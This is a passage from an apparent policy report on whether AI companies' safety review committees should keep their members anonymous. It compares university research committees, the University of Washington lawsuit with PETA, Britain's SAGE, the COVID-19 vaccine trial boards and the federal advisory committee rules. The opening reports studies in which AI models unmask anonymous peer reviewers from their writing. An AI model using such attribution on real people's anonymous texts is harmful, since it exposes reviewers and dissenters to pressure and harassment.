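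The software ranked the right paper first for 34.6% of the reviews, and for 56.4% when Wang and Luo used a stronger AI model in the last step. Random guessing would have succeeded about 0.5% of the time. A match identifies a paper rather than a person, but most papers have only a few authors. When the researchers had AI rewrite the reviews in neutral language, the basic version still succeeded 20.5% of the time, because rewording a review doesn't remove the reviewer's technical interests.

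These rates may not hold at a conference like ICLR, which has many more papers to choose from. Authors at F1000 also sign their replies to reviewers individually, which gave the software a cleaner sample of each person's writing than a team's joint reply would.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) suggests that anonymity is weaker still. The researchers tested AI models on 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people had written for ICML in 2020. The conference had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One researcher, who had helped run the conference, did this part of the work alone so that the others never saw the reviews. Without a list of candidates or web access, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews.

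The result depends heavily on how much a person has published. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the writers of 78% of a set of public reviews when it rated itself as very familiar with them, but it almost never identified writers it was unfamiliar with. Many of the 2020 reviewers have presumably published a good deal since then, which may have made them easier to recognise than newcomers. On a safety committee, a well-known researcher would be at much greater risk of being identified than a lawyer or an operations manager who has published nothing.

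These findings weaken the case for publishing unsigned dissents and circulating assessments without names, two of the more promising ways to protect committee members. Executives may be able to identify the writer more easily than outsiders, because they have years of the members' emails and internal documents to compare. A short statement agreed by the whole committee would be safer. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 68% of a smaller set of private reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries by senior reviewers, although just two people wrote all the summaries.

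### Anonymity in a large pool and a small one

The number of people who could have written a review greatly affects how easy it is to identify the reviewer, even before anyone analyses the writing. ICLR had 18,054 reviewers in 2026. If four of them reviewed a paper and its author picked a name at random from the full list, the chance of picking one of the four would be about 1 in 4,500.

Suppose an AI company says that its safety committee has eight members, all from its senior staff of forty, but does not name them. A random guess at a member would be right one time in five. If the committee excludes anyone who works on the model under review, and ten of the forty do, the chance rises to 8 in 30, or about 27%. A lobbyist could reach every member without guessing by emailing all forty senior staff.

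A small clue is also worth more in a small group. Suppose someone wants to know who wrote an unsigned dissent, and it contains a turn of phrase that one employee is ten times as likely to use as anyone else. If everyone in the pool was equally likely to be the writer at first, the chance that this employee wrote it becomes:

| People who could have written it | Chance before the clue | Chance after the clue |
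|---|---|---|
| 18,054 conference reviewers | 0.006% | 0.06% |
| 40 senior staff | 2.5% | 20% |
| 8 named committee members | 12.5% | 59% |

The last row shows a drawback of publishing the roster. It cuts the number of possible dissenters from forty to eight, though it does not reveal who dissented. A company that wants both a public roster and unsigned dissents should expect colleagues to work out who wrote many of them, and should tell candidates so before they agree to serve.

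## University research committees: the University of Washington lawsuit and the rules on rosters

American universities have used standing committees to review their own risky research for about fifty years, and these committees are the closest established equivalent to an AI company's internal review group. Most members work for the university and judge their colleagues' projects, and the university can lose a grant if they refuse one. But federal rules specify what kinds of people must sit on the committees, and federal officials can inspect their records. No American law applies similar rules to the groups that review AI models.

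A university with a wide range of research usually has three such committees:

- an institutional review board (IRB), which reviews studies of people, such as drug trials and psychology experiments;
- an institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC), which reviews experiments on animals;
- an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews work with genetically engineered material and often with other biological hazards.

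A project may need approval from more than one committee. The University of Washington (2026) told state health officials that its animal committee reviews every animal study, and that work with biological hazards also needs authorisation from its biosafety committee. Every six months the animal committee inspects all rooms where animals live or undergo procedures. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) makes its own unannounced inspections at least once a year.

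Human-subjects boards and animal committees can veto a project, a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. University officials may stop a project either body has approved, but they may not go ahead with one it has refused.

### Public meetings with unnamed members

The University of Washington's animal committee has between 34 and 40 members and alternates, all unpaid volunteers. It meets in public every month, takes comments from the audience and publishes its minutes. Until August 2025 it named only its chair, the neuroscientist Jane Sullivan, and the lead veterinarian. The minutes listed everyone else by initials and gave votes as totals. The university's *August 15th, 2024 IACUC Meeting Minutes* (2024), for example, record one vote as 12 in favour, none against and two abstentions.

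The *November 17, 2016 IACUC Meeting Minutes* (2016) already use initials for members, so the practice had lasted nearly nine years, if not longer, when it ended. Two members had the same initials that year, so the minute-taker added "Public" after one set and "Scientist" after the other.

The university appointed the committee members and knew who they were, and federal inspectors could also identify them. The public could watch online as they discussed an experiment but could not look up who they were.

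The university kept the names private because of harassment. In court filings, members described people using the comment period to call researchers "sadistic" and compare the university to Auschwitz. One activist learned the names of Sullivan's cats, repeated them at several meetings and asked how she would feel if researchers experimented on the cats' spinal cords. *P Poe 5 et al v. University of Washington et al*, a 2024 order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, cites Sullivan's statement that activists had picketed the homes of two committee members. An earlier order from the same court, *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2022), states that opponents of animal research had kidnapped some members' pets.

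The filings also described harassment of scientists who were not on the committee. The director of the university's primate research centre had received unsolicited weapons magazines and threatening texts on a personal phone. A researcher at another institution had received death threats, and an animal rights group had sent letters to the researcher's neighbours giving the researcher's name and home address.

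This is more evidence of pressure than exists for AI oversight bodies. The best-known attacks in AI were on a chief executive's home. But the worst pressure was on people already well known for their own experiments, and the courts eventually disagreed about how much this showed about the risk to committee members.

### Three injunctions and three reversals

People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which campaigns to end animal experiments, asked for the names under Washington State's Public Records Act. The act requires public bodies to release records unless an exemption applies. In March 2021 the university gave PETA the names and email addresses of almost all the current members. That June PETA asked for every appointment letter since 2014, which would also identify former members and alternates. PETA said it wanted to check members' credentials and whether the committee was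 legally constituted.

In February 2022 the university told members that it would release the letters unless they got a court order. Sullivan and her colleagues sued. Over the next three years, district judges blocked the release three times with preliminary injunctions, which apply while a case continues, and the appeals court overturned all three.

| Date | Court | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
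| April 2022 | District | Release blocked | Harassment might deter members from exercising a right to associate freely |
| February 2023 | Appeals | Reversed | Serving on an official committee is not private association |
| May 2023 | District | Release blocked | Privacy and personal security |
| December 2023 | Appeals | Overturned; case to be dismissed | An order could not help the two named plaintiffs, whose names were or might be out already |
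| April 2024 | District | Release blocked, in a new lawsuit | Privacy, given the threats |
| December 2024 | Appeals | Reversed | Names and official roles are not sensitive enough |
| April 2025 | District | Injunction refused | Members had not shown that disclosure would do serious damage |

In 2022 the district court thought the public would learn little of value from the letters. People could already watch the meetings, and three outside organisations could check the members' credentials: the USDA, the Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a private accreditor, AAALAC International. According to the members, PETA had complained to all three over the previous five years, and each had looked at the credentials and found nothing wrong. The judge also noted that the university could not take back a name after releasing it.

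The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit did not dispute any of this. In *Jane Sullivan v. University of Washington* (2023), it contrasted the committee with groups whose membership lists the US constitution protects, such as civil rights organisations. People join those groups to promote shared beliefs, whereas the university had appointed the committee's members to satisfy a federal law, which also sets the committee's purpose and duties. One of the three judges, Sidney Fitzwater, added that the members' fears might be well founded and that the state could still exempt their names from its records law.

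In 2024 the district judge, John Chun, accepted that a name is not normally private, but he thought the threats changed that and that members had joined expecting the university to keep their names confidential. At the appeal hearing, one of the judges said that the members played a small part in public policy, "and with that comes some criticism". The appeals court disagreed with Chun again. Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit sides with PETA* quotes the court's view that members' identities were "far from the heartland" of what the constitution protects, such as a person's medical history.

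Press organisations supported PETA throughout. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued in *Sullivan v. The University of Washington* (2022) that public access to members' names guards against an industry taking over the committees meant to oversee it. The group also argued that openness matters more when a committee's subject is controversial. Opponents of disclosure would say the reverse, because controversial subjects attract the most harassment.

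### The refusal of April 2025

After losing on constitutional grounds, the members turned to the records law. Under that law, a judge can block the release of a record only if an exemption covers it and the release would clearly not be in the public interest and would substantially and irreparably damage a person or a vital function of government. Chun ruled on 10 April 2025 that the members were unlikely to meet this standard (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order re: Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

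Members had warned that disclosure would make it hard to recruit. Chun replied that the university had appointed about 20 people since March 2021, when it gave PETA the first list. Almost everyone on that list was still serving, and the committee had kept working. It had cancelled one meeting, in December 2024, after a message that its leaders called "frightening" and "menacing". The sender had used an email address that the university publishes for complaints, so the release of the list had not caused the cancellation.

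The evidence on recruitment is weaker than it looks. The 20 newcomers joined a committee that still hid its members' names from the public, and a court order protected them for much of the time. They had not agreed to let the university publish their names. We also don't know how many candidates refused, and a count of appointments would not reveal a loss as modest as the one in the BMJ's trial of signed reviews.

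Chun's figures are also hard to reconcile. A group of 34 to 40 people that kept almost everyone and added 20 should have grown to more than 50. The 2021 list may have left out the alternates, or some of the newcomers may have resigned. Most of the listed members stayed, which is better evidence because they knew that PETA had their names.

On harm to individuals, Chun noted that the researchers with the worst experiences had promoted their work in the media and at public events, and that none of them sat on the committee. He saw no reason to think that its "relatively inconspicuous scientists" would be treated the same way. Sullivan had been publicly known for years and did not claim substantial harm. She said she was "now a little scared" only after the anonymous email.

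Chun also found no evidence that the mistreatment of Sullivan depended on her name being public, but the episode with the cats suggests that some of it did. An activist could have shouted at an unnamed chair, but could hardly have learned the names of that person's pets. Chun's discussion of harm doesn't mention the kidnapped pets or the pickets outside members' homes either. He may have thought the evidence for them was weak, but he didn't explain.

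Chun had blocked the release a year earlier based on much of the same evidence about researchers outside the committee. He explained that he had assumed then that the members had a constitutional right to privacy, but the appeals court had since ruled that they did not. The different result therefore came more from that ruling than from any new finding about the danger.

All these rulings concern a public university. Chun relied on the principle that people have a right to know who their public employees are, and on a state law that does not cover private companies. The case gives nobody a right to know who sits on an AI company's review group. It is useful to a company mainly as an example of what happens when a group that expected anonymity loses it.

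### Full names and the complaint about reserved seats

All sides agreed to end the case on 28 April 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Stipulation of Dismissal*, 2025). The committee kept using members' initials. In a letter for PETA and another campaign group, Hawkes argued that this broke the state's open-meetings law, including its ban on secret ballots (*University of Washington Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee*, 2025). Waldman reports that the state attorney general's office then told PETA that members' full names would appear in appointment letters, meetings and minutes (*Victory! University of Washington Animal Oversight Committee to Reveal Members' Full Names*, 2025). PETA says the first meeting under the new practice was on 21 August (*The Culture of Secrecy Ends at the University of Washington*, 2025).

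PETA's science adviser, who spoke at that meeting, was a former member of the committee, so the campaign already had help from someone who knew at least some of the people the university was trying to shield. A company that promises reviewers anonymity faces the same risk whenever one of them leaves.

When the lawsuit began, an advocate for biomedical research told the press that anyone seeking the names could have only one motive, to "generate fear and anxiety" (Seattle Medium's *Members Of University Research Committee Jointly File Lawsuit Against University Of Washington*). PETA put the names to another use on 20 November 2025, when it complained to the US Department of Health and Human Services that the university had given insiders the seats that federal policy reserves for two kinds of animal committee members. At least one member must be someone whose main concerns are not scientific,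 such as a lawyer or a member of the clergy, and another must have no other affiliation with the institution and no close relative affiliated with it.

In *UW Ran Corrupt Animal Experiment Oversight Committee* (2025), PETA alleged that the committee had lacked valid authority for at least 29 months between 2020 and 2025, while it decided on roughly 1,500 experiments. According to PETA, the non-scientists included people who had helped run or promote animal research, and the supposed outsiders included a former university employee, a donor married to another former employee, and someone who had once experimented on animals. PETA asked the government to recover grants, retract papers and fine the university and individual members.

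These are one party's claims, and some of the numbers are imprecise. Brown, in *PETA Reveals Improper Experiment-Approval Panel at University of Washington*, bases the total on an average of 55 decisions a month. A later PETA page (Jones, in *Is Your School's Animal Care Committee Corrupt?*) gives the period as 32 months instead of 29 but reports the same total of 1,500.

The university denied the allegation. MyNorthwest's *PETA's federal complaint claims conflicts of interest on UW animal board* quotes a spokesperson saying the committee was properly constituted and that both the USDA and the Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare had confirmed it. The spokesperson added that a non-scientist member may be a university employee and that members may belong to professional organisations. PETA replied that the USDA has no power to judge compliance with the health department's policy. The quoted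 reply did not address the Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, which does have that power.

The university seems to be right that the committee's non-scientist may work for it, because federal policy treats the non-scientist and outsider requirements separately. It is harder to judge whether the outsiders qualified, because the rule bars people affiliated with the university, and a job that ended years ago or a marriage to a former employee does not obviously count as affiliation. Based on what PETA has published, the university chose outsiders friendlier to animal research than a typical member of the public, but it isn't clear that it broke the rule. Brown and Jones both write that NIH has confirmed that it is investigating or will investigate. No official finding appears to be public as of December 2026.

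NIH's finding would help settle the case's recurring disagreement over whether outsiders need members' names. The judge in 2022 thought they did not, because government agencies were already checking members' qualifications. If NIH decides that the university filled the seats wrongly, then those confidential checks missed the problem for years, and campaigners found it within months of getting the names. If NIH clears the university, then the checks worked, and publishing the names mainly led to an accusation.

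No rule currently reserves seats on an AI company's review group, so a company that published its roster could not face this kind of complaint. The roster would be more useful if the company first promised, for instance, that at least two members would hold no shares and would not report to anyone in charge of a product. Outsiders could then compare the roster with the promise.

### Costs to the named members

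Since August 2025, no one appears to have published a report of a newly named member being harassed. That is encouraging, but victims often keep quiet, and no one seems to have surveyed the members.

Committee members have lost some privacy. Brown's article named the people in the disputed seats and gave details of one member's marriage, donations and adult child's degree. *Unveiling IACUC members* (Dufie and Anderson, 2025) suggests releasing information about members' public duties while protecting home addresses and facts about their families. This would work for most members, but the rule on outsiders' seats excludes close relatives of people affiliated with the university, so checking compliance requires some knowledge of those members' families. A government inspector could check this in private, but that would work only if the inspector actually did it.

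Named members can also be quoted in formal complaints. In May 2026 the committee discussed a monkey that had received 20 micrograms of a drug instead of about 8.5. The same laboratory had earlier given ten monkeys the wrong strain of virus because of a labelling error. PETA (2026) wrote to federal officials the following month, criticising the committee's response and quoting two people at the meeting by name. One had asked whether the researchers had read the label. The other thought the laboratory had been overwhelmed, but still blamed it for inattention or poor communication.

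At the Federal Reserve, members asked fewer questions after they learned that the public would read their words. In this meeting, people still asked blunt questions under their own names on a public video stream. But this is only one meeting, and its members had always spoken in public, so the change was smaller for them than it would be for reviewers used to meeting in private.

Around the time the names came out, people were accusing the committee of being both too soft and too hard on researchers. In July 2025, the USDA looked into an anonymous complaint that the committee had treated a researcher unfairly and did not substantiate it, according to the University of Washington's *Statement on meeting of UW Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee* (2025). In August, PETA (2025) reported that the committee had taken the rare step of suspending a researcher's experiments, which a committee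 that only approved what its colleagues wanted would not have done.

The same USDA inspection found a more serious fault. The committee had sent a warning letter about an elderly primate being transported without the proper procedures, then withdrawn it despite the attending veterinarian's concerns. One animal had been euthanised shortly after it arrived. Inspectors could see this because they had access to the university's records and staff, and a list of the committee's members would not have revealed it.

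### Who may see the three rosters

Federal rules treat the members of the three committees quite differently, though all three review similar colleagues at the same institutions.

| Committee | Seats required | Names available to the government | Names available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human subjects (IRB) | At least five, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone unaffiliated | Institution keeps the list; officials may inspect it | No federal requirement |
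| Animals (IACUC), under federal health funding | At least five, including a veterinarian, an animal researcher, a non-scientist and someone unaffiliated | Chair and veterinarian named in filings; the rest on request | No federal requirement |
| Biosafety (IBC) | At least five, including two people unaffiliated | Full roster filed with NIH | Names and roles, under a policy effective June 2025 |

The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, requires an institution to keep a current list of its review board's members by name. The list must give each member's degrees, relevant experience and any relationship with the institution, such as employment, consulting or stock ownership, and state the point of view the member represents. Authorised federal officials may inspect and copy it. Institutions had to send the list to the government until a revision took effect in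 2019. They now only have to keep it, although a separate registration still identifies the chair.

The regulation gives neither the public nor the researchers under review a right to see the list. Under international guidelines for drug trials, sponsors, investigators and regulators may ask for it. Some universities post their rosters online, while others will only give a sponsor a statement that the board meets the membership rules. At a public university, a state records law may give anyone access to the list, as it did in Washington.

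The Common Rule also requires a board's minutes to record who attended, how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, and what the members disagreed about. The minutes need not record how each member voted. A member with a conflict of interest may answer the board's questions but not take part in the review. An inspector can therefore compare the list of attendees with the members' declared ties to see whether someone should have withdrawn.

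An AI company could use almost the same system, adding each reviewer's reporting line to the list and having a regulator or auditor inspect it. The weakness, which PETA's complaint raises, is that a confidential list protects nobody if the inspector doesn't read it carefully.

The rule on animal committees is looser. The federal health policy lets a university use numbers or symbols instead of members' names in its filings with the Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, except for the chair and veterinarian. The university must still show that the members are qualified and provide their names if officials ask. The Washington members argued that this policy overrode the state's records law. Chun rejected the argument because the policy allows symbols but doesn't require them. He also noted that at least one other public university in Washington publishes its animal committee's roster.

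In a statement that Chun cited in 2024, Sullivan said that a substantial majority of the large institutions that receive most NIH funding do not publish their committee rosters. PETA is now asking people at other universities for tips about badly constituted committees. If NIH upholds PETA's complaint, more universities will probably have to defend how they filled the seats reserved for outsiders, and some may prefer to publish the names before anyone demands them.

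### Publishing the biosafety rosters

NIH took the opposite course with biosafety committees. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 28 March, NIH announced that from 1 June it would publish the rosters of all active committees registered with it, including every member's name and role. It would also post contact details for each committee's chair and biosafety officer. Institutions would have to publish the minutes of meetings held on or after 1 June, with any allowable redactions. Previously, they had to provide minutes only on request.

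NIH presented the policy as a way to build public trust. It imposed the change on thousands of committees at once, without testing it first and regardless of whether they had received threats. The policy also covers private institutions, which state records laws generally do not.

The biosafety committees are a good comparison for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because members of both may know things that would help someone make a weapon. NIH still decided to name the biosafety members. Most of them are academics whose specialities anyone can find in their papers, so a spy or criminal would learn little from the roster. An AI company's reviewers may have published less, so naming them could reveal more.

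Institutions have responded unevenly. The University of Washington biosafety committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) from 20 August list members, including staff of the university's primate centre and animal welfare office, by full name, department and role. The next day, the animal committee met with its members identified by full name for the first time, after more than three years of litigation.

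At Washington State University, minutes from 28 August still identify biosafety members by initials (WSU (2025)), but they also list each person's department and role, and describe one community member as coming from the local city council. Anyone with NIH's roster could match most of the initials to names in a few minutes. The initials now mainly keep a member's remarks from appearing in a web search for their name, which may still help members worried about casual harassment.

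Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the policy has led to harassment, resignations or better decisions. NIH could study resignations using its rosters for thousands of committees, some of which had published their members' names before June 2025. It could compare how many members left those committees in the following year with how many left the committees whose names became public for the first time. A difference would be better evidence about recruitment than the 20 appointments in Seattle, because the members NIH compared would have known their own names were going to be published.

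## Government science panels and vaccine trial boards whose members were kept secret

The biosafety committees that NIH named in 2025 each review work at a single institution. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British and American governments withheld the names of scientists whose judgements affected whole countries. Officials gave reasons that an AI company might also give, such as members' safety and the risk that members would be lobbied. Most of the names became public within about a year, so we can compare what officials feared with what happened.

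### Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives British ministers scientific advice in a crisis. Its membership changes with the expertise each emergency requires, as ITV News' *Partial list of Sage membership released* (2020) explains. In early 2020 it discussed how fast the coronavirus was spreading and what a lockdown might achieve, but the government would not say who was taking part.

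Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to a parliamentary committee on 4 April that the government was keeping the names secret on the advice of its infrastructure security agency, to keep members safe and shield them from lobbying. Members could identify themselves, and several prominent ones had already done so. Lobbyists could therefore easily find the scientists who often spoke to the press, and the public still could not tell which fields the others came from.

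On 24 April the Guardian named 23 people who had attended a SAGE meeting, including Dominic Cummings, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief political adviser. A later Guardian report, reposted by INGSA as *No 10 facing fresh calls for transparency over Sage pandemic advice*, said he had "played an active role" in the group's meetings. Downing Street replied that he went to understand the science, and had occasionally asked questions or offered help. Ministers were telling the public that they were following scientific advice, so it mattered whether a political adviser had helped shape that advice or only listened to it.

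A list of members would not have revealed this, because Cummings was not a member. The public needed to know who attended each meeting. At the end of May, the British government began publishing SAGE's minutes, which record attendance. If an AI company published only a list of its safety reviewers, the public similarly would not know whether its head of product sat in on every discussion.

The Guardian's list also started an argument about expertise. Vallance said public health was well represented because at least four people from Public Health England came to every meeting. Public health specialists reacted with "incredulity", according to a BMJ news story, *Covid-19* (2020). After the government published a fuller list, the virologist Polly Roy counted only one basic virologist on it, though she thought one or two others might have some background in the field (Science Media Centre, *expert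 reaction to publications of membership of SAGE and related subgroups*). Outsiders could not have made either criticism while the names were secret. Both criticisms may be overstated, because specialists tend to want more people from their own field on a committee, and a member may know more than a job title suggests.

*Government publishes names of scientists in advisory group* (Horti, 2020) reported that the official list of 4 May named 50 members of the main group and the members of seven sub-groups. The government had asked everyone for permission to publish their names, and two members of the main group refused. The London Economic reported that Downing Street had planned from the start to name only those who agreed, because of the same worries about security and lobbying.

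If the two refusals came on top of the 50 names, about 4% of members chose to stay unnamed. That is a low figure for a frightening time, but it does not measure how many scientists would have declined to join a group with a public roster, because the people asked had already served. It does suggest that a list can stay nearly complete even when members may opt out. But a member with an embarrassing conflict of interest can use that option as easily as one who has received threats. A company that offers it could require an auditor to check the unnamed members' interests.

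### Abuse of British advisers

The fear for members' safety turned out to be reasonable. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer who took part in SAGE, told Britain's Covid inquiry in 2023 that people had threatened to cut his family's throats and that the police had advised the family to leave home for a time. He worried that such treatment would discourage people from taking similar jobs in a future crisis. Strangers also accosted Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer and SAGE's co-chair, in a London park.

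Both men were on national television almost every week, so their experience is weak evidence of what happened to a statistician whose name appeared once on a government web page. In a survey published by the journal *Nature* in October 2021, 15% of 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19 reported death threats. This survey also covered scientists with a public voice rather than committee members as such, and people who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to respond.

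None of this evidence separates the effects of being listed from those of giving interviews. The government kept updating its list of participants, *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020), until July 2022, and scientists kept agreeing to be named, which is mild evidence that being listed was bearable. An AI company could reduce the danger further by publishing the roster but leaving interviews to a spokesperson, who would need security support from the start.

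### The COVID-19 vaccine trial boards

Large drug trials usually have a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of independent experts who look at the results while the trial is still running. CNN (2020) explained that nobody else could see who had received a vaccine and who a placebo, including the doctors running the trial, the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. In a typical vaccine trial of 2020:

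1. Researchers gave half the volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, without knowing which was which.
2. They counted cases of COVID-19 in the two groups combined.
3. When the total reached an agreed number, the board looked at how the cases divided between the groups.
4. The board recommended continuing, pausing or stopping the trial, or announcing the result.

At the first such check of Moderna's vaccine, in November 2020, the board could see that 90 of the 95 cases were in the placebo group and five were in the vaccine group. The groups were the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 1 − 5/90 of cases, or 94%. Moderna's shares rose by almost 10% on the day it announced the result, so an investor who had learned the split a day earlier could have made a lot of money.

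One federally appointed board monitored the Moderna, Janssen, AstraZeneca and Novavax COVID-19 vaccine trials, and the government did not publish its members' names while they served. Pfizer paid for its own trial and had a separate board. According to NC State's *Behind the Scenes of COVID-19 Vaccine Review*, an interview with a member of the federal board, that board had 11 members from four countries. ACRP's *DSMB Reports How it Monitored the COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (2021) counts 12 experts. The member interviewed by NC State joined after a letter from Anthony Fauci on 9 June 2020.

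### What the boards' secrecy protected

The usual argument for keeping a monitoring board's members secret is that manufacturers and investors would otherwise press them for early results. Such a leak occurred in 2008, when Sidney Gilman, a neurologist who chaired the safety committee for an Alzheimer's drug trial, gave disappointing results to Mathew Martoma, a hedge fund manager, before they became public. Martoma's fund made or avoided losing about $275 million. The two men had met through a firm that sells investors access to experts, which suggests that a determined investor can find a board member without a public roster. Rules against trading and paid consulting address this danger more directly than anonymity does.

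Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a different reason in Penn Today's *Secret, powerful panels will pick COVID-19 vaccine winners*. She said anonymity protects members from people desperate for treatment, and that having to tell a patient "I can't help you" would be "an unreasonable burden". She was probably speaking from experience, since she co-wrote the account that the federal board's members published the next year. Readers in 2020 had no official list they could use to check whether she was on the board.

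Members also worked under political pressure. ACRP recalls that in August 2020 President Donald Trump accused a "deep state" at the FDA of delaying vaccines. Trump later suggested that one could be ready before the November election. A board that paused a trial in October might well have angered the president, and if its members had been named, his supporters would have known whom to blame. Such a pause was a real possibility, since AstraZeneca's trial had halted in early September after a participant developed neurological symptoms.

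An AI company's reviewers might face similar pressure shortly before a release. They too would hold test results that could move a share price, and a powerful person might be impatient to hear that the product was safe. But a vaccine trial's sponsor cannot see the results separated by trial group until the board allows it, whereas an AI company's executives can usually read the safety test results whenever they like.

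### How the vaccine board's members became known

Before the trials ended, KFF Health News' *These Secret Safety Panels Will Pick the COVID Vaccine Winners* identified the federal board's leader as Richard Whitley, a specialist in children's infectious diseases at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and called his group a "small, secret panel". Once he was named, anyone could find out that he was also a director of Gilead Sciences, which sold the COVID-19 treatment remdesivir.

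Gilead had no vaccine in the trials Whitley was monitoring, so the tie was indirect. The government may have examined it and reasonably decided that it did not matter. But a company selling a treatment has some interest in how soon vaccines arrive, and the public could not judge whether the tie mattered until a reporter identified Whitley as the chair.

The public also had reason to look closely at who had chosen the board. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which Fauci directed, had helped develop Moderna's vaccine and also appointed the experts who would judge its trial. There is no sign that this influenced them, but the institute knew who the members were and had an obvious stake in a good result. DeepMind's undisclosed ethics board had the same weakness, since the company under review presumably knew every member.

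In June 2021 the members published a description of their work in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* under their own names. ACRP called publishing such details of the process an "unusual step", though the final report of a large trial often names its monitors. Universities then publicised the work, and Emory University's *Article Offers Behind-the-Scenes Look* (2021) identified the biostatistician Reneé Moore as a member.

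The federal board's members gave up their anonymity when the article appeared, while they were still monitoring trials. By then the first vaccines were in wide use and the most contentious results were public. An AI company could similarly name a model's reviewers some months after its release. But a trial's board eventually disbands, while a company's safety group moves on to the next model, so a product manager who learned who opposed one release would know whom to lobby about the next.

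### The US committee on dangerous pathogens

Some experiments make viruses more dangerous so that researchers can learn how a pandemic might start. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some of these experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a committee to review such projects before funding them. The committee's chair, Christian Hassell, became publicly known, but the department did not publish the names of the other members.

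In February 2019, *Science* reported that the committee had approved two bird flu projects without any public announcement. The department said it could not release the reviews because they contained confidential information from grant applications. That explains why it might withhold a researcher's unpublished plans, but not why it could not name the reviewers, since their names were not in the applications.

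The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who directed a centre for health security at Johns Hopkins University, criticised the secrecy in *The Washington Post* that month. They mainly objected that the government had approved experiments with a small chance of starting a pandemic without letting the public see how it weighed the risks and benefits. A published roster would have let outsiders check whether the reviewers included people who might want money for similar work, but outsiders could not have judged the approvals without also knowing the reasons for them.

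The committee also saw only the projects that funding agencies referred to it, and they referred only a handful over several years. Publishing the members' names and the committee's reasons would not have exposed this problem. NIH decided, for example, that a grant supporting research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan did not need the committee's review, and critics thought the agency had read the rules too narrowly. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute without knowing which projects an agency considered referring and why it decided not to. An AI company's safety group is just as easy to bypass if the managers it oversees decide which models are risky enough to review.

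Government advisers recommended broader and more transparent oversight in 2023, and in May 2024 the White House issued a policy covering more pathogens and experiments. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and suspended funding for the most dangerous work in the meantime. Neither the policy nor the order appears to have required the government to name the people who review these projects. NIH began publishing the biosafety rosters that June, which left volunteers who review routine laboratory work at universities with less anonymity than the officials who had reviewed possible pandemic viruses.

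### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

American law normally favours openness about outside advisers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses for advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. The agency must:

- file a charter stating the committee's purpose;
- balance the membership among different points of view;
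- announce meetings in advance and normally hold them in public;
- keep minutes that list who attended;
- let the public see the committee's papers, with some exceptions.

The government also publishes members' names in a searchable database. The act exempts committees made up entirely of federal officials, so it would not have covered the pathogen committee if the department described its membership accurately. The exemption makes some sense for ordinary staff meetings, since an agency could hardly function if it had to advertise each one. But it also lets the people closest to a decision stay unnamed while the agency names its outside advisers, as happens at AI companies too.

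The vaccine trials are a good example of how the secret and open systems can work together. A confidential board protected the data while Pfizer's trial was running. When the results were ready, the FDA put them before an advisory committee that comes under the act. Before the FDA made its decision, the committee's named experts questioned the results on a live broadcast on 10 December 2020 and backed the vaccine by 17 votes to four, with one abstention. The public could see how each member voted.

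The act also covers NIH's grant reviewers, whose work is more private. NIH usually publishes a review panel's roster before the panel meets, but closes the discussion of applications to the public and does not tell applicants which members reviewed their work. AI companies could copy this arrangement fairly easily, though it would protect members less in a small group.

Publishing a roster does not protect members from dismissal by the official who appoints them. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccine recommendations. Because the names were public, reporters could compare the old members with their replacements almost at once, which gave critics evidence.

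The act is weaker on conflicts of interest. Outside experts usually declare their finances to the agency, which generally keeps the forms confidential. The bodies in this table differ mainly in how they treat names, and much less in how they treat members' interests:

| Body | Members' names | Members' conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE, before May 2020 | Withheld, though members could identify themselves | Not published |
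| Federal vaccine trial board, 2020 | Withheld; the press named the chair | Not published |
| Pathogen review committee | Withheld, apart from the chair | Not published |
| Committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act | Public | Usually declared to the agency in confidence |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2026 | Public | Declared to the UN, with no individual declarations published by July |

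### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess research on the technology's risks and benefits. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members serving three-year terms in a personal capacity. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures.

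The UN's *Panel Members* page lists the members' names and affiliations, and the appointments drew objections before the panel had met. When the General Assembly voted on them in February 2026, Ukraine's representative objected to the Russian nominee, saying that this person had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank, according to a UN summary. Although the names were public, the United States complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported.

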